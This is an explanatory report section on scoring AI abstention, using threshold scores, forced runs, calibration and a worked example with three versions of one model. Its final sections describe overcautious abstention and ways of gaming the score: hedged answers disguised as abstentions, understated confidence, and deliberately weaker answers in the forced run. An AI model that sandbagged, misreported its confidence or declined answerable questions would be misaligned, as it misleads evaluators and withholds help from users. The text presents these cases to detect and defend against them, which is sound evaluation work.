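With a fixed question set, no system's failures can remove questions from the test. Zhang and colleagues compared methods only on questions for which every method produced a usable reply, because they wanted to study abstention separately from output failures. In a test of products, questions that led to unusable replies should stay in. A user who gets a garbled reply has to rely on the fallback, so the reply scores 0, and the evaluator reports how often such replies occur.

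Keeping some questions private helps show whether developers have trained on the public ones. Artificial Analysis found little sign of this in AA-Omniscience v1.1. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points.

To measure the fallback, the evaluator can have people search for answers to the same questions without the system. A refusal may also improve the fallback. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, recommends that a model that declines should tell users how to find reliable information. If this raised their chance of finding the answer from 0.5 to 0.7, the refusal would be worth 0.2 more than silence. The evaluator could credit that gain only by showing the refusals to the people searching.

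Asking a model for its confidence can change whether it answers. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from a GPT-5 mini prompt, coverage fell from 56% to 25%. Moon asked for confidence in a second message, after the model had replied, so the request could not affect whether the model answered. This method is safer unless the product itself asks for confidence.

### Three versions of one model

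Suppose A, B and C are the same model with three different rules for abstaining, and each gets the same 1,000 questions. A answers all of them, B declines the 400 it is least sure of, and C declines 800.

| System | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions | Score at t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
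| B | 540 | 60 | 90% | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| C | 196 | 4 | 98% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy on answered questions ranks C first for every user. The threshold score ranks A first when t is below 0.4, B first from 0.4 to 0.86, and C first from 0.86 to 0.98. Above 0.98, users do best with the fallback alone. The top rank changes at 0.4 because 160 (40%) of the 400 answers that A gives and B withholds are right, and at 0.86 because 344 (86%) of the 400 answers that B gives and C withholds are right.

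The evaluator can find the intervals by drawing many new sets of 1,000 questions at random from the original set, with repeats, and recalculating the scores for each set. Moon did this 2,000 times, using the same draws for every model so that a draw with many hard questions affected them all. At t = 0.5, B leads A by 0.08, with a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.12. At t = 0.9, C leads B by 0.16, but the interval is wider, from about 0.02 to 0.30, because each wrong answer subtracts nine points.

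The number of questions limits the range of t that a test can cover. At t = 0.99, a wrong answer loses 99 points. C's score is then −0.20, with an interval of roughly plus or minus 0.39, and it depends on just four errors. An evaluator who cares about users with t this high needs many more questions.

### What the forced run adds

In the forced run, B gave 160 right answers and 240 wrong ones to the questions it had declined. C gave 504 right and 296 wrong, so it was right on more than half of the questions it had declined.

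Zong and colleagues use a forced run to distinguish well-aimed abstention from mere refusal. They calculate the share of wrong answers that the system withheld and the share of right answers that it gave. B withheld 80% of the wrong answers and gave 77% of the right ones, while C withheld 99% of the wrong answers and gave 28% of the right ones. They add the two shares and subtract 1, which gives 0.57 for B and 0.27 for C. A system that always answers gets 0, and one that abstains at random also gets 0 on average.

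*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of questions a model answered correctly under one prompt that it declines under another. Here that share is 23% for B and 72% for C.

Zong and colleagues' combined measure is also a threshold score on a different scale. If a is the model's accuracy when it answers everything, then

combined measure = (gain over the fallback at t = a) / [a(1 − a)].

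For B, the gain at t = 0.7 is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.12, and 0.12/0.21 = 0.57. Because each model's threshold is its own accuracy, the measure is better for examining one model's abstentions than for ranking models with different accuracies.

Their results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA show that the measures can rank two prompts differently. When the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% of the questions and got 22% of those wrong. With I-CALM, their longer prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. The short prompt has the lower error rate, but I-CALM does better on the combined measure, by 0.44 to 0.35. The threshold scores are equal at about t = 0.5, so I-CALM is better for users with lower thresholds and the short prompt for users with higher ones. With the short prompt, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions, yet its error rate of 12% was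 the lowest of any method they tried on that model.

The forced run also makes it fair to compare the systems' confidence, because every system answers every question. Suppose the model in the example states a confidence of 0.98 on the 200 questions that C answers, 0.86 on the next 400 and 0.40 on the last 400. These match its accuracy in each group, so the reliability term is zero. Resolution is 0.062 over all 1,000 questions, but only 0.003 over the 600 that B answers and zero over C's 200. An evaluator who saw only the answered questions might conclude that C's confidence was useless, although all three versions have the same confidence on each question.

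Giving users these confidences would help them more than any of the three abstention rules. The Brier score over all 1,000 answers is 0.148. If users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each user applies their own, the average gain over the fallback is (0.70 − 0.148)/2, or 0.276. The average gain is 0.20 with A's rule, 0.24 with B's and 0.10 with C's.

### Do forced answers show what the system would have said?

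A forced answer may differ from the one the system would have given when it abstained, and there may have been no such answer. Moon compared the models' own abstentions with those based on a separate confidence estimate at the same coverage. The models withheld 6.8 more right answers per 100 abstentions than the confidence estimate would have. But some answers changed between the normal run and the forced one, and two other ways of handling those changes gave differences of 1.3 and 14.8.

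Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess only after the model had abstained, whereas Moon forced an answer to every question in a separate run. Moon's method requires more queries, but it shows how often answers change on questions the model was willing to answer. If 10% of those answers change, the forced answers to the withheld questions are probably no more stable.

The forced run can still reveal needless abstention. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on true-or-false logic questions. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average. Without that option, they correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had marked "Unknown", compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The paper treats these abstentions as a bias, and a user with a threshold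 of 0.5 would have been better off with answers. A user with a threshold of 0.75 would have wanted the model to decline most of these questions, unless it could pick out the ones it was likely to get right.

Evaluators cannot rely on asking a model why it abstained. When Ling and colleagues did so, the models' answers described the question as unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases, although every question had an answer. The models also abstained almost as often when the third option was an unrelated word such as "Cerulean". An evaluator should therefore try more than one wording before treating an abstention rate as a property of the model.

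Because of these doubts, the threshold score in step 5 uses only the first run. If the forced answers are misleading, the explanation of a system's score may be wrong, but the score does not change.

### Choosing t and producing one number

Setting t is a value judgement, but so is choosing any of the benchmark scores described earlier. Publishing the values of t at which the ranking changes makes the choice of t less important. In the example, people who disagree about whether t should be 0.5 or 0.8 would both choose B.

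Sometimes t does not affect the ranking. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each got 38.8% of the questions right at the first stage of grading, but Llama got 30.0% wrong and Gemma got 58.7% wrong. Llama is therefore better for every user with a threshold above zero. At t = 0.5, Llama scores 0.09 and Gemma scores −0.20.

An evaluator can produce a single number for a leaderboard by declaring in advance how much weight each threshold gets. For a fixed set of answers, the gain over the fallback is a straight line in t, so the average gain over any group of users equals the gain at their average threshold. If users are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, the average threshold is 0.7, and the gains are 0 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.056 for C. Averaging the threshold score itself gives more weight to users with high thresholds and is equivalent to using t = 0.75, but the order is still B,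 C, A.

Wu and colleagues make even weights the default for BAS, their average of the threshold score, so that leaderboards can use it consistently. They also tried two sets of weights that favour high thresholds, on three models and three tests. The scores changed a lot, but the order of the models never did. This is weak evidence because it covers only three models, and the example of A, B and C shows that weights can matter. A leaderboard should link its single number to the full set of scores.

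### Attempts to game the score

A developer might make a system decline every question on a hard topic. Suppose B would answer 70 of 100 tax law questions correctly. Declining all of them lowers its score by 0.04 at t = 0.5 and raises it by 0.02 at t = 0.75, where users would do better with the fallback. The procedure therefore penalizes this tactic whenever the answers are good enough to be useful.

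An average over all topics can still hide that some groups get fewer answers than others. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that declines medical questions in Swahili because it lacks the competence to answer them. The abstentions are correct, but Swahili speakers get less help than others. Ravikumar recommends reporting each group's abstention rate and accuracy on attempted questions, using questions of equal difficulty. If the model abstains more often for one group but is just as accurate on the questions it attempts, it is probably too cautious with that group.

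A system that never answers always scores 0, which ranks poorly at low thresholds but may rank first at high ones. Ravikumar rescored eight older models on SimpleQA, and never answering beat all of them at t = 0.5 and t = 0.67, because the best accuracy on attempted questions was 47%. Ravikumar considers this ranking right for making decisions but useless for measuring capability, and both points are fair. Users can see when to prefer the fallback from the row for a system that never answers, while the results at lower values of t and in the forced run show the models' knowledge. GPT-4o, for example, was second of the eight in accuracy but sixth at t = 0.5, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions.

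Hedged answers are harder to stop. A system could word its doubtful answers so that a grader takes them for abstentions while a user takes them for answers. At t = 0.9, every ten wrong answers graded as abstentions raise a score on 1,000 questions by 0.09. Moon found that two language models used as graders agreed for 97.5% of replies on whether the system had abstained. At that rate they would disagree on 25 replies in 1,000, which may be too many for a close comparison. In Moon's comparison of abstention methods, regrading two or three of each model's 500 replies would have erased the differences at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. A second grader can reveal this problem. Giving the answer its own field in the reply, and grading whatever appears there, would prevent most of it but might also change how often the system abstains.

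A developer might also have a system understate its confidence to seem careful. This doesn't affect a score based on the system's own abstentions, but it appears in the reliability diagram as points above the diagonal, and it lowers any score that applies users' thresholds to the stated confidence. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right and the model states 0.6, users with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 turn down an answer that would have helped them, and the expected BAS falls from 0.48 to 0.42. Overstating the confidence as 0.99 would lower it to 0.07. Wu and colleagues proved that stating the true confidence gives the best expected score under any weights, provided that every range of thresholds has some weight.

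The procedure is weakest against a system that behaves differently in the forced run. If B deliberately got only 40 of its 400 withheld questions right, instead of 160, its threshold score would stay the same, but Zong and colleagues' combined measure would rise from 0.57 to 0.79. B would then look much better at choosing when to abstain than it is. A developer who wanted the system to seem more capable could instead give it extra computing time for the forced answers.

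Comparing the two runs on the questions that B answered both times may reveal a general change in effort, but it would miss a change limited to the withheld questions. Choe and colleagues propose randomly disclosing withheld answers. This would be a stronger check, but it works only if the system prepares an answer before deciding whether to give it. A language model that declines in its first sentence may never have prepared one.
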